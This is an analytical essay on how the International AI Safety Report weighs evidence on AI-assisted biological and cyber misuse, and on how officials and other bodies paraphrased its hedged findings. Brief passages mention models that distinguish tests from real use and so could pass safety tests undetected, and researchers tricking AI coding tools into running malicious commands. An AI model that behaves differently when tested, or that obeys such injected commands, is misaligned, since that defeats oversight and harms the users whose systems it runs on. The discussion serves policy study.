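One of the 2025 key findings describes in a single sentence expert opinion on large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. According to Bengio, some experts think "such risks are decades away", while others think AI could cause "societal-scale harm within the next few years".

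An official concerned only with biology learns almost nothing from this sentence, because it could describe groups of experts who would give the official opposite advice. Suppose Bengio had asked ten experts. The sentence would be true if all ten thought AI-assisted biological attacks were decades away and four of them expected mass unemployment within three years. It would also be true if all ten feared a biological attack within three years and four of them thought loss of control was decades away.

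The two halves of the sentence also describe different things. A risk is a chance of harm, so someone who sees a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack in the next five years could say the risk exists today. The same person could agree that AI "could" cause such harm soon, while expecting it will not. Another expert with the same estimate might call the danger remote. Under the sentence's wording, the two would fall into opposing camps even though they agree on the probability.

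"Decades away" cannot be literally correct for hacking, because the same edition reports that state-sponsored groups had already used AI to support their hacking. The phrase makes sense only if it refers to attacks large enough to harm whole societies, and the sentence does not define how large that is.

The executive summary sets out the range of expert opinion on loss of control, but not on biology. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it could be so severe. In the biology section, Bengio describes "substantial debate" about whether the risks from novices are credible, given the lack of published laboratory tests. He also writes that rapid progress on tests makes large-scale risks from near-future models increasingly hard to rule out. The section does not identify any experts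 who think biological misuse is decades away, though some may exist.

The official would have learned more from a sentence such as "Researchers disagree about whether AI could help a novice turn a written plan into a weapon, and nobody has published a test of the laboratory work." The 2026 key developments improve on this by covering biology and hacking in separate entries and leaving out the combined sentence.

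### Evidence the writers could not weigh

Evidence on biological misuse is missing from the Report for three reasons, and an official would need to respond differently to each.

| Reason | Does the evidence exist? | Who might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments classify research on threats | Yes | Security agencies, in some countries |
| Laws and treaties deter realistic tests | Often not | Nobody, except through harmless substitutes |
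| Companies and researchers withhold results | Yes | Those who ran the tests, perhaps in confidence |

In the 2025 executive summary, Bengio writes that "much of the relevant research is classified", which makes it hard to judge the overall biological and chemical danger. The writers have therefore not weighed some of the relevant evidence. In the opening box of the biology section, he adds that policymakers need to "integrate classified threat research" into their decisions.

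Officials in a country with a large intelligence service may be able to consult secret evidence, while officials elsewhere may have only the public evidence. The Report is supposed to give governments a shared understanding, but on this subject they start from unequal information.

Anyone without access to the classified evidence, including officials, can only guess whether it is more alarming than the public evidence. It might show that hostile groups use AI effectively, or that they keep failing for reasons AI cannot fix. According to the 2025 box, the confidential material includes evidence about malicious actors' "technical bottlenecks", and some of that evidence could well be reassuring.

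Legal limits can also prevent anyone from producing the evidence at all. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention require member countries to prevent the development and use of such weapons. In the 2025 box, Bengio states that testing is "often prohibited". In the body of the report, he writes more cautiously that treaty commitments "may" constrain research into whether AI can create more dangerous pathogens, and are likely to constrain direct assessment of tools for designing toxins. The 2026 edition is similarly cautious, and adds that even publishing a study might break the rules.

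Researchers often replace dangerous tasks with what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", such as growing low-risk bacteria. The value of the results depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, which researchers cannot easily check without attempting the latter.

Companies and researchers also withhold results. The 2026 edition mentions a study of novices funded jointly by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, which had not yet reported its results. Bengio and colleagues add that some evaluators publish little or nothing because the results are sensitive. This can be responsible, but it may distort the public record. Imagine ten trials, four of which find that AI gives substantial help. If the researchers publish all six reassuring trials but only one of the four alarming ones, the public will see substantial help in one of seven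 trials (14%) rather than four of ten (40%). If companies published only the results that made their models look impressive, the public record would instead overstate how much AI helps.

The secrecy problem is less visible in the 2026 summaries. The executive summary's entry on biology mentions that material barriers are hard to judge, and the section's opening box mentions that uplift studies are hard to run, but neither mentions classified research. An official comparing the two executive summaries could think the problem had eased, but the body of the 2026 report gives no sign that it has. A separate box still describes relevant data as "often classified", particularly data on how states use AI.

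### The evidence dilemma, premise by premise

Missing evidence leads to the evidence dilemma, the Report's main argument about policy. It has four premises.

| Premise | Example | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves quickly and unpredictably | Scores on biology and hacking tests rose sharply within a year | Test scores may rise faster than the danger |
| Evidence about risks arrives slowly | The largest laboratory trial tested models that were over six months old when its results came out | Governments could pay for faster studies |
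| Acting on weak evidence can be costly | Limits on hacking research could weaken defenders | Some measures are cheap or easy to reverse |
| Waiting for strong evidence can be costly | Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release | Waiting costs little if the danger is not real |

If all four are true, governments will often have to decide before they have strong evidence, and neither choice is safe. One choice may still be worse than the other, so officials still have to compare their downsides. The Report does not do this for any particular measure.

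The stated risks of acting early became more serious between the 2025 and 2026 editions, while those of waiting became less serious, and the writers do not explain why. In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". In the 2026 chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues write that acting early might lead to "ineffective or even harmful" policies, while waiting could leave society "vulnerable".

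The interim report had favoured action more strongly. In its conclusion, Bengio invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone protection against serious harm. On that basis, he argued for an urgent effort to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

Some critics of the 2025 wording think it makes regulation without proper evidence look respectable. They argue that there would be no dilemma if the evidence were sufficient, so the Report must be treating action on insufficient evidence as a serious option. They also distrust studies that other researchers have not scrutinised. This distrust is partly justified in biology, where several of the most alarming results come from company tests that outsiders cannot fully check.

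Defenders of the wording reply that limited evidence is different from no evidence, and that decision-makers can account for uncertainty without waiting for it to disappear. For example, a safeguard that costs £10 million a year and would halve the chance of a £5 billion attack is worth paying for if that chance is above 0.4% a year. An equally effective safeguard that costs £1 billion a year is worth paying for only if the chance is above 40%. The strength of evidence an official should demand therefore depends on the measure. The calculation helps less when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they may for biology.

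The opposite objection is that demanding firm evidence favours delay, and the 2026 edition provides most of the grounds for it. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers know what safety problems arose and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this private. A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Major laws typically take years, while AI improves from month to month. If a government refuses to act without proof, the companies that hold the evidence can partly decide when it acts.

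This is a strong argument for making companies disclose more, but a weaker one for restricting AI, because almost any new technology could be restricted on the same grounds. People who want early restrictions should at least say what evidence would persuade them to lift the restrictions.

Both sides can support measures that produce evidence. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, discusses the dilemma and describes an emerging consensus, even among countries that regulate AI very differently, that governments and developers must promptly close the gap between test results and real-world performance. According to the 2026 edition, China, the EU and the United States have all called for or begun measures to produce evidence faster, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures will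 probably help more with hacking than with biological misuse. Incident reports reveal little about extremely rare attacks, and companies cannot safely publish every result, though they could share some with a regulator in confidence.

Bengio also writes in the 2025 edition that risk management frameworks may reduce the dilemma. Some require safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. He presents both as ways forward, but if nobody has tested whether a model can help novices with laboratory work, a developer may release it under the first kind of rule and not under the second. The choice between them determines who bears the burden of proof, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

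Rules that depend on evidence of danger also need reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 key developments that testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous model could therefore pass its tests without triggering the safeguards.

The dilemma hardly arises for some measures. The 2026 biology section notes that better laboratory safety, new antiviral drugs and less spread of disease indoors could reduce biological risks "whether AI-enabled or not". A government could justify these measures by the threat of natural outbreaks alone.

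### Too alarming, too inconclusive or too close to companies

Seoighe found the interim report too bleak. The Logic's news article *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* called the same report "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and summarised its conclusion as a field moving very fast in no clear direction. These two reactions do not show that the report is well balanced, because a text can be both bleak in tone and inconclusive in substance.

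Bengio gave a better defence in his foreword to the interim report, arguing that dissecting experts' differences prepares the way for informed policy. If the evidence is inconclusive, an accurate summary will be too. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose to concentrate on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. This focus may make the Report seem more worrying than AI as a whole.

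Concern about company influence goes back to the first edition. In his note to the interim report, Bengio said he had excluded comments from the private sector "to avoid conflicts of interest". The biology section still relied heavily on evidence from a company, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. In the same note, Bengio invited companies and civil-society groups to submit evidence, reasoning that companies drive most progress in AI and contribute research on its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition.

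The 2026 edition's treatment of uplift trials gives critics a more specific reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues report that AI without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, and cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. They discount earlier trials that found little or no effect, partly because their samples were small. That criticism applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's trial, which had only eight to ten people in each group, while OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, which found no significant effect, had 25.

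The writers had good reason to give the newer trial more weight, since the earlier ones tested models that were out of date by 2026. They also called for larger studies. Still, a reader would think that small samples were a weakness only of the reassuring studies. This suggests that the writers examined reassuring results more critically than alarming ones. It does not show that companies influenced the text, because a company, OpenAI, ran one of the reassuring trials.

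Bengio also campaigns as a scientist for action on AI risks, which complicates the question of balance. In his February 2026 interview with Transformer, he specified that he was making some remarks as a researcher and not as Chair. Speaking as a researcher, he said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and compared it to the management of nuclear risks. He also said in that role that he did not know whether scientists would solve the alignment problem (making AI behave as people intend) before AI transformed society.

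Other remarks in the interview have no such label. He said that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use, and that slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The 2026 edition describes limits to current safeguards, but it does not make this comparison, and it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. An official could easily quote these remarks as findings of the Report.

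The distinction can disappear completely in news coverage. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covers Bengio's presentation of the 2025 edition in Paris, where he warned that the race to build more powerful AI could have "harmful" effects. A photo caption in the article says the Report "pushed for tighter regulations". The caption may reflect something Bengio said at the event, but the edition states that it does not recommend specific policies.

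## How officials cited the conclusions

Some officials simply welcome the Report, which they can do without having read its section on biology. Others repeat a general point, such as the need to manage risks, or a specific finding about biological or cyber misuse. Only the specific findings include caveats that an official could keep or drop, so only citations of those findings can show how well the Report's wording conveys its caveats to officials.

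### Welcomes and general points

In their forewords to the three editions, ministers welcomed the Report as a whole but did not vouch for any particular statement in it. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, did much the same when he sent the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee. Kyle (2025) starts his letter with the government's plans for economic growth, calls the Report "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety" and points out that it makes no policy recommendations. He does not mention biology or hacking.

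Kyle wrote in his letter that the Report showed "significant progress" towards an international consensus on AI's risks and capabilities, while the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both statements can be true, but a committee that read only the letter would probably expect more agreement than the edition contains.

The UK government also overstated the Report's independence by claiming on its publication page that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Companies and government nominees commented on the draft, and the same page describes industry's input as valuable. It would have been more accurate to say only that the Chair and writers had the final say.

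On that page, the government offered the full 2025 edition in English but only the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. It added these translations on 18 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit where the Report's team presented the edition. An official who relied on a translation would have read that AI "sometimes performed better" than human experts at planning biological weapons, but would not have seen the 72% figure behind that phrase or learned that OpenAI had not tested the model's usefulness for novices.

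The one conclusion Kyle repeated was that people will enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks are managed properly. The Australian government chose almost the same point for its page on the 2025 edition. Hardly anyone would dispute it, so it is convenient to quote, but it doesn't show how closely officials kept to the report's wording.

The evidence dilemma is a general point that is harder to cite accurately, because a citation has to include the downsides of both acting early and waiting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition's version in full, including both downsides. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

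The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also cites the dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026. The UN General Assembly created the panel, which has 40 experts and is co-chaired by Bengio. The panel writes in its executive summary that by the time evidence exists, "it might be too late" to make decisions. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 edition that early measures may be ineffective or harmful, but the panel's summary leaves this out.

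### Six specific citations

The table compares six citations of a biological or cyber finding with the Report's wording. "Kept" means the citation conveys the same limit on the claim as the Report, "weakened" means it conveys a weaker limit, and "dropped" means it conveys none.

| Who cited the Report | The Report's wording | The citation's wording | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | 2025: evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks "is gradually emerging" | "unclear but growing evidence" | Kept |
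| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | 2025: some experts think societal-scale harm could come "within the next few years" | "within the next few months" | Weakened |
| Australian government, on the 2025 edition | 2025: AI had "low to moderate success" in automating attacks | "hacking help", listed as a risk | Dropped |
| Australian government, on the 2026 edition | 2026: whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe "remains uncertain" | "increasing evidence" of "real-world harms", with cyberattacks as an example | Dropped |
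| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | October 2025 Key Update: AI "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, on "limited and contested" evidence | "potential assistance for private actors" | Weakened |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | 2026: attackers can run open-weight models where no company can monitor them | "the possibility of malicious application", such as producing malware | Kept |

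None of the six citations reverses a hedge, but they are too few to show how often officials get the wording right. The sample is also unusually favourable, because Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Australia had a seat on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. Governments with no such connection may paraphrase more loosely. Only the Australian pages are a government's own words; experts working under an official mandate wrote the California and UN texts.

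### A faithful paraphrase in California

Bommasani and colleagues divide AI risks into those with established evidence of harm, such as scams, and those for which the evidence is "unclear but growing". They put AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks in the second group, along with large-scale job losses and loss of control. "Growing" is slightly stronger than "gradually emerging", but "unclear" offsets this. They warn that they are describing the evidence "very succinctly".

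They carry the uncertainty into their advice, which is rarer than quoting it accurately. Because the evidence is inconclusive, they look for policies that would produce more of it, such as company disclosures, outside testing and the reporting of harmful incidents. They also ask policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning any danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines, which is the same comparison used in uplift trials. A state official could follow this advice without assuming that AI-assisted biological attacks are either likely or imaginary.

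They improve on the Report in one respect by explaining why the experts disagree. The Report's key findings give only the range of opinion. Experts differ in how they interpret models' abilities, such as scientific reasoning, and in how much they think those abilities add to the danger.

The paraphrase gets the timescale wrong. According to the 2025 edition, optimistic experts thought such risks were decades away, while pessimistic experts thought AI could cause societal-scale harm within the next few years. The California report changed "years" to "months", which, taken literally, meant that some experts thought a disaster was possible before the end of 2025. This was probably a slip, because Bommasani and colleagues reproduce the rest of the sentence closely and do not argue for a shorter timescale. A legislator could not have noticed the error without opening the 2025 edition.

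### From California's report to its legislature

Bommasani and colleagues update the evidence with company documents. They write that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks for novices "has grown", even since they released their draft in March 2025. Some of their examples support this, including OpenAI's statement in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But two others, from OpenAI and Anthropic, date from late February, before the draft came out.

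Their wording is also looser here than in their summary of the Report. They write that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists", without mentioning that the experts and the model were answering written questions. They also misstate Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. In the California version, it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. That is also true, since Anthropic acted as a precaution, but it is the opposite of what the company wrote. A careful team of academics made this mistake, so ministers' speechwriters could make it too.

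State Senator Scott Wiener then used the updated evidence, rather than the summary of the Report, to promote SB 53, his bill on frontier AI. In his press release, Wiener writes that leading companies and researchers acknowledge increasing risks of "catastrophic damage", then quotes the California report's claim that evidence of weapons risks for novices "has grown". The quotation is accurate, but it does not specify how much the evidence has grown. The word "unclear", which the same experts had applied to the evidence on biological attacks one page earlier, does not appear in the passage he quoted.

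A qualification can be lost even when nobody misquotes anything. The Report described weak but emerging evidence, the California experts repeated that description and added newer material, and a politician quoted the newer material. That material was relevant, because the 2025 edition's text was already six months old by June, but the claim now rested on what companies had reported about their own products, not on the Report's review of the field.

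### Australia's short summaries

The Australian government describes each edition on a short web page. For the 2025 edition, it lists "hacking help" among the risks of AI, between scams and unreliable answers. The phrase isn't false, but it leaves out how common or effective the help is, including that AI still failed at much of what testers asked and that traditional methods remained dominant.

The Australian government writes that the 2026 Report presents increasing evidence that AI systems "are creating real-world harms", and gives cyberattacks as an example of malicious use. The Report does present strong evidence that attackers use AI, but it describes the effect on the scale and severity of attacks as uncertain. Attackers who used AI might have carried out the same attacks without it.

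The Australian wording is milder than the Report's on whether attackers use AI. The government writes that people "can" use AI to facilitate cyberattacks, while the Report says that attackers "actively use" it. The Australian summary therefore understates the best-supported claim, that attackers use AI, and overstates the less certain claim that AI adds to the harm. A sentence of about the same length could have avoided both problems: "Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but its effect on the damage is uncertain."

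Neither page mentions biological misuse, so an Australian official who read only these pages would not learn that the Report covers biological weapons. The government had room for only a few examples and may have preferred ones that ordinary readers would recognise. The government also writes that the 2026 findings highlight a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management practices. That inference is reasonable, but it is the government's own, since the government notes on the same page that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

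### The Report's own press release

An official preparing a speech in a hurry is more likely to read a press release than a long scientific review. In its release for the 2026 edition, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report keeps the main hedge on biology, writing that companies strengthened their safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This wording closely follows the edition's key developments and, like them, omits the important fact that none of the three developers in the 2025 cases had concluded that its model had crossed its main danger threshold.

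The passage on hacking changed more. In the key developments, Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses for the claim that attackers, including state-linked groups, use AI. The press release states that "malicious actors such as criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks" and gives no source. The claim is well supported, but an official who repeats it from the press release will not know that it came mainly from companies. The sentence also omits state-linked groups, which matter most to security agencies, and the uncertainty about whether AI has increased the scale or severity of attacks.

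The release mentions an AI agent's top 5% ranking but omits the 77% figure for software flaws, so it avoids the edition's apparent mistake of merging two competitions.

The release also quotes Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, who welcomed the Report as part of "a strong scientific evidence-base" but did not refer to any finding. Because the quotation appears below the bullet points on weapons and hacking, a journalist could easily write that he had endorsed them. He praised the evidence base in general, and the evidence in that edition ranges from strong on attackers' use of AI to mixed on novices' use of it in biology.

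Officials who used the press release for the first Key Update faced a different problem. The release applied a single phrase, "definitively rule out", to three companies' separate decisions, so a minister who quoted that sentence word for word would have been inaccurate about at least one of the companies.

### What the UN panel wrote about biology

The UN panel's preliminary report covers many more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, including farming, schools, jobs and children's rights, so misuse is only a small part of it. Like the Report's writers, the panel's members had full discretion over the text and do not commit any government. They include two American and two Chinese experts, all serving in a personal capacity. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

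The panel mentions biological misuse in several places, with different degrees of confidence.

| Place | Claim | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | AI "may allow novice private actors" to cause harm in six fields, including biotechnology | None |
| Box on cyber capabilities | AI could give private actors "potential assistance" in spreading biological threats | October 2025 Key Update |
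| List of evidence gaps | AI "is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for engineered agents, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | "Studies", unnamed |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Key Update imprecisely. It attributes the claim to "recent evaluation standards", but the Key Update reviews evidence and sets no standards. A government official might reasonably give more weight to a concern that came from a testing standard. The panel uses the word "potential" to show that the help is only possible, but omits that the evidence was limited and contested. Its version is still more cautious than the Key Update's own summary box, according to which AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats.

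The entry in the list of evidence gaps is the most informative of the three. It separates the panel's view that AI is reducing the expertise needed from the open questions of how large the danger is and under what conditions someone could deliberately cause a pandemic. But "studies show" is too strong for the claim about expertise, because the two trials of February 2026 had found a large benefit for novices at a computer and no significant one in the laboratory. "Some studies suggest" would have been more accurate.

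The panel attaches no probabilities or confidence levels to any of these claims. Like the Report, it uses words such as "may" and "potential", and it separately lists subjects where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list is useful because officials can quickly see from it that biological misuse is an unsettled question, but it has the weakness of appearing near the end of the document. According to the launch page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the executive summary was available in six languages but the full text only in English and French. Readers of the Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish versions therefore had the warning about novices without the entry explaining how little anyone understands the risk.

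The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military subjects. The panel therefore leaves out military aspects of biological and chemical misuse, and its list of evidence gaps refers only to people and groups outside governments. Its omission of state weapons programmes does not mean it found that they pose little risk.

### What the UN panel wrote about hacking

The panel had newer evidence on hacking than the 2026 edition, whose evidence stopped at December 2025. The panel devotes a box to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found many previously unknown software flaws in early 2026, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI has to reproduce a known flaw, the best score rose to 83.1%, from 66.6% for the previous generation of models and 22.6% a year earlier. Reproducing a flaw that someone has already described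 is easier than discovering one, and much easier than carrying out a whole attack.

In the box, the panel reports that advanced models drove a "1,000% surge" in the monthly discovery of flaws in the Firefox browser. But security fixes rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, which is an increase of about 1,300% to 2,000%. Engineers were working through a backlog of old flaws that month, so the comparison does not show how many new ones the models would find each month afterwards.

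The panel is less careful than the Report about company sources. Most of the examples in the box come from Anthropic or from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and used Anthropic's model. The panel gives no reference beside several of them and, unlike the Report, which uses an asterisk, does not mark industry sources. Elsewhere, it criticises dependence on companies, writing that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". An official could miss that this criticism applies to some of the panel's own evidence.

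In the executive summary, the panel writes that criminals and "bad actors" have used AI to assist in cyberattacks. Unlike the 2026 edition, the summary does not name state-associated groups. Perhaps the panel's members thought state hacking came too close to military matters, or were just compressing the evidence. The panel agrees with the Report that it is not settled whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and adds that the outcome depends partly on how quickly operators of critical infrastructure adopt AI for defence.

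The panel also reports that researchers tricked AI programming tools into running malicious commands at rates of up to 84%, though the average was presumably lower. The AI was the target here, but a hurried reader might take the figure for the success rate of AI-assisted attacks.

The panel cites the 2026 edition to support several claims, mostly general ones on subjects such as the evidence dilemma and fragmented AI governance. It lists the edition under two different reference numbers. Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so officials should not count agreement between them as two independent findings.

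### How UN officials described it

Senior officials were more confident than the panel. In comments carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the report's message was clear and "the cost of waiting is rising". He urged leaders to act without delay. The panel had written only that waiting for evidence might make it too late to act, and had described its role as avoiding policy prescriptions. Guterres is entitled to draw a political conclusion, but he added some of the urgency himself.

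Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went further in a UN press release, describing the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". That description does not fit the evidence on misuse, because the panel collected existing research without repeating any tests and complained that outsiders cannot properly check AI developers' claims.

Xinhua also reported Bengio's comment that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This resembles the companies' "could not rule out". The comment is true, but science can guarantee very little about any powerful technology, and the comment includes no estimate of how likely the harm is. The closest statement in the report is the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions.

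### Governments that used other evidence

Some politicians discussed the same dangers but cited other sources. On 29 January 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 edition came out, a member of the House of Lords raised the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that follows the UK Parliament, the speaker referred to a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that individuals might develop weapons capable of killing millions. The speaker then quoted a report that the UK's AI Security Institute had published the month before, to show that Amodei was "not alone".

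A UK minister similarly cited the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, rather than the International AI Safety Report, in a written answer about AI and weapons of mass destruction. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* includes the answer. The Institute runs its own tests and can brief departments in confidence, so a British minister has little reason to rely on a year-old summary of public evidence, even without doubting it. Governments without such an institute have fewer alternatives to the international report.

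The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the risk a lower priority in *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), written for a hearing in May, three weeks before the experts' report appeared. The committee wrote that researchers had found AI "can facilitate" the creation of biological and chemical weapons, and it accepted that the consequences could be catastrophic. But it called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, in contrast to the concrete harms of automated decisions about jobs, housing and bail.

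The committee's two statements are compatible, because AI might be able to help with a weapon that nobody is trying to build. But they show how differently officials can frame the same evidence. The Report treats thin evidence as a reason to look harder at emerging risks, whereas a legislator who can pass only a limited number of bills might start with the harms that have already happened.

The United States has distanced itself the most. It never publicly explained its absence from the 2026 edition, so it is unclear whether it rejected the findings on misuse. It objected to the UN panel because of the organisation's mandate, but a government could object on those grounds and still accept an international body's findings on hacking.

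### Why a citation does not prove influence

Officials often cite a document to support a decision they have already made. Newsom requested the California report four months before the 2025 edition came out, so the edition cannot have prompted his request. The UK government commissioned the Report and hosts its secretariat, so it would have been embarrassed not to welcome it. Kyle's letter shows that the government valued the project, but it doesn't show that any finding changed his mind.

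An official who welcomes the Report may also lack the power to act on it. In the written answer on weapons of mass destruction, the minister said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kyle had led, does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas that other departments control. The technology secretary could therefore be persuaded by a finding about biological weapons without any change to the rules. Anyone tracing the finding's influence would have to examine decisions in the departments responsible for security, which rarely publish their reasoning.

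Some people also worked on more than one of these documents. The contributor list Bengio published with the 2026 edition includes Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers of the California report, and Jessica Newman, who reviewed its draft. Percy Liang was a Senior Adviser for both the interim report and the California report. If two documents make the same argument, one may have influenced the other, or people who worked on both may have brought the argument to each.

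The clearest record of one document changing another involves California's own expert report. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says that its amendments add further recommendations from that report. The amendments would require developers to set out capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeds them and document their response. This is much better evidence of influence than a citation, because the committee names both the source and the resulting change. But it shows the influence of the experts' advice on transparency, not of the International AI Safety Report's findings on biology or hacking.

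To show that the Report influenced a decision, a researcher would need more than a citation, such as a draft rule that officials changed after reading a finding, or a minister's account of an option they rejected because of it. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence either. A civil servant may use an argument from the Report without naming the source, and staff at the AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat, could pass on its findings in an unrecorded meeting.
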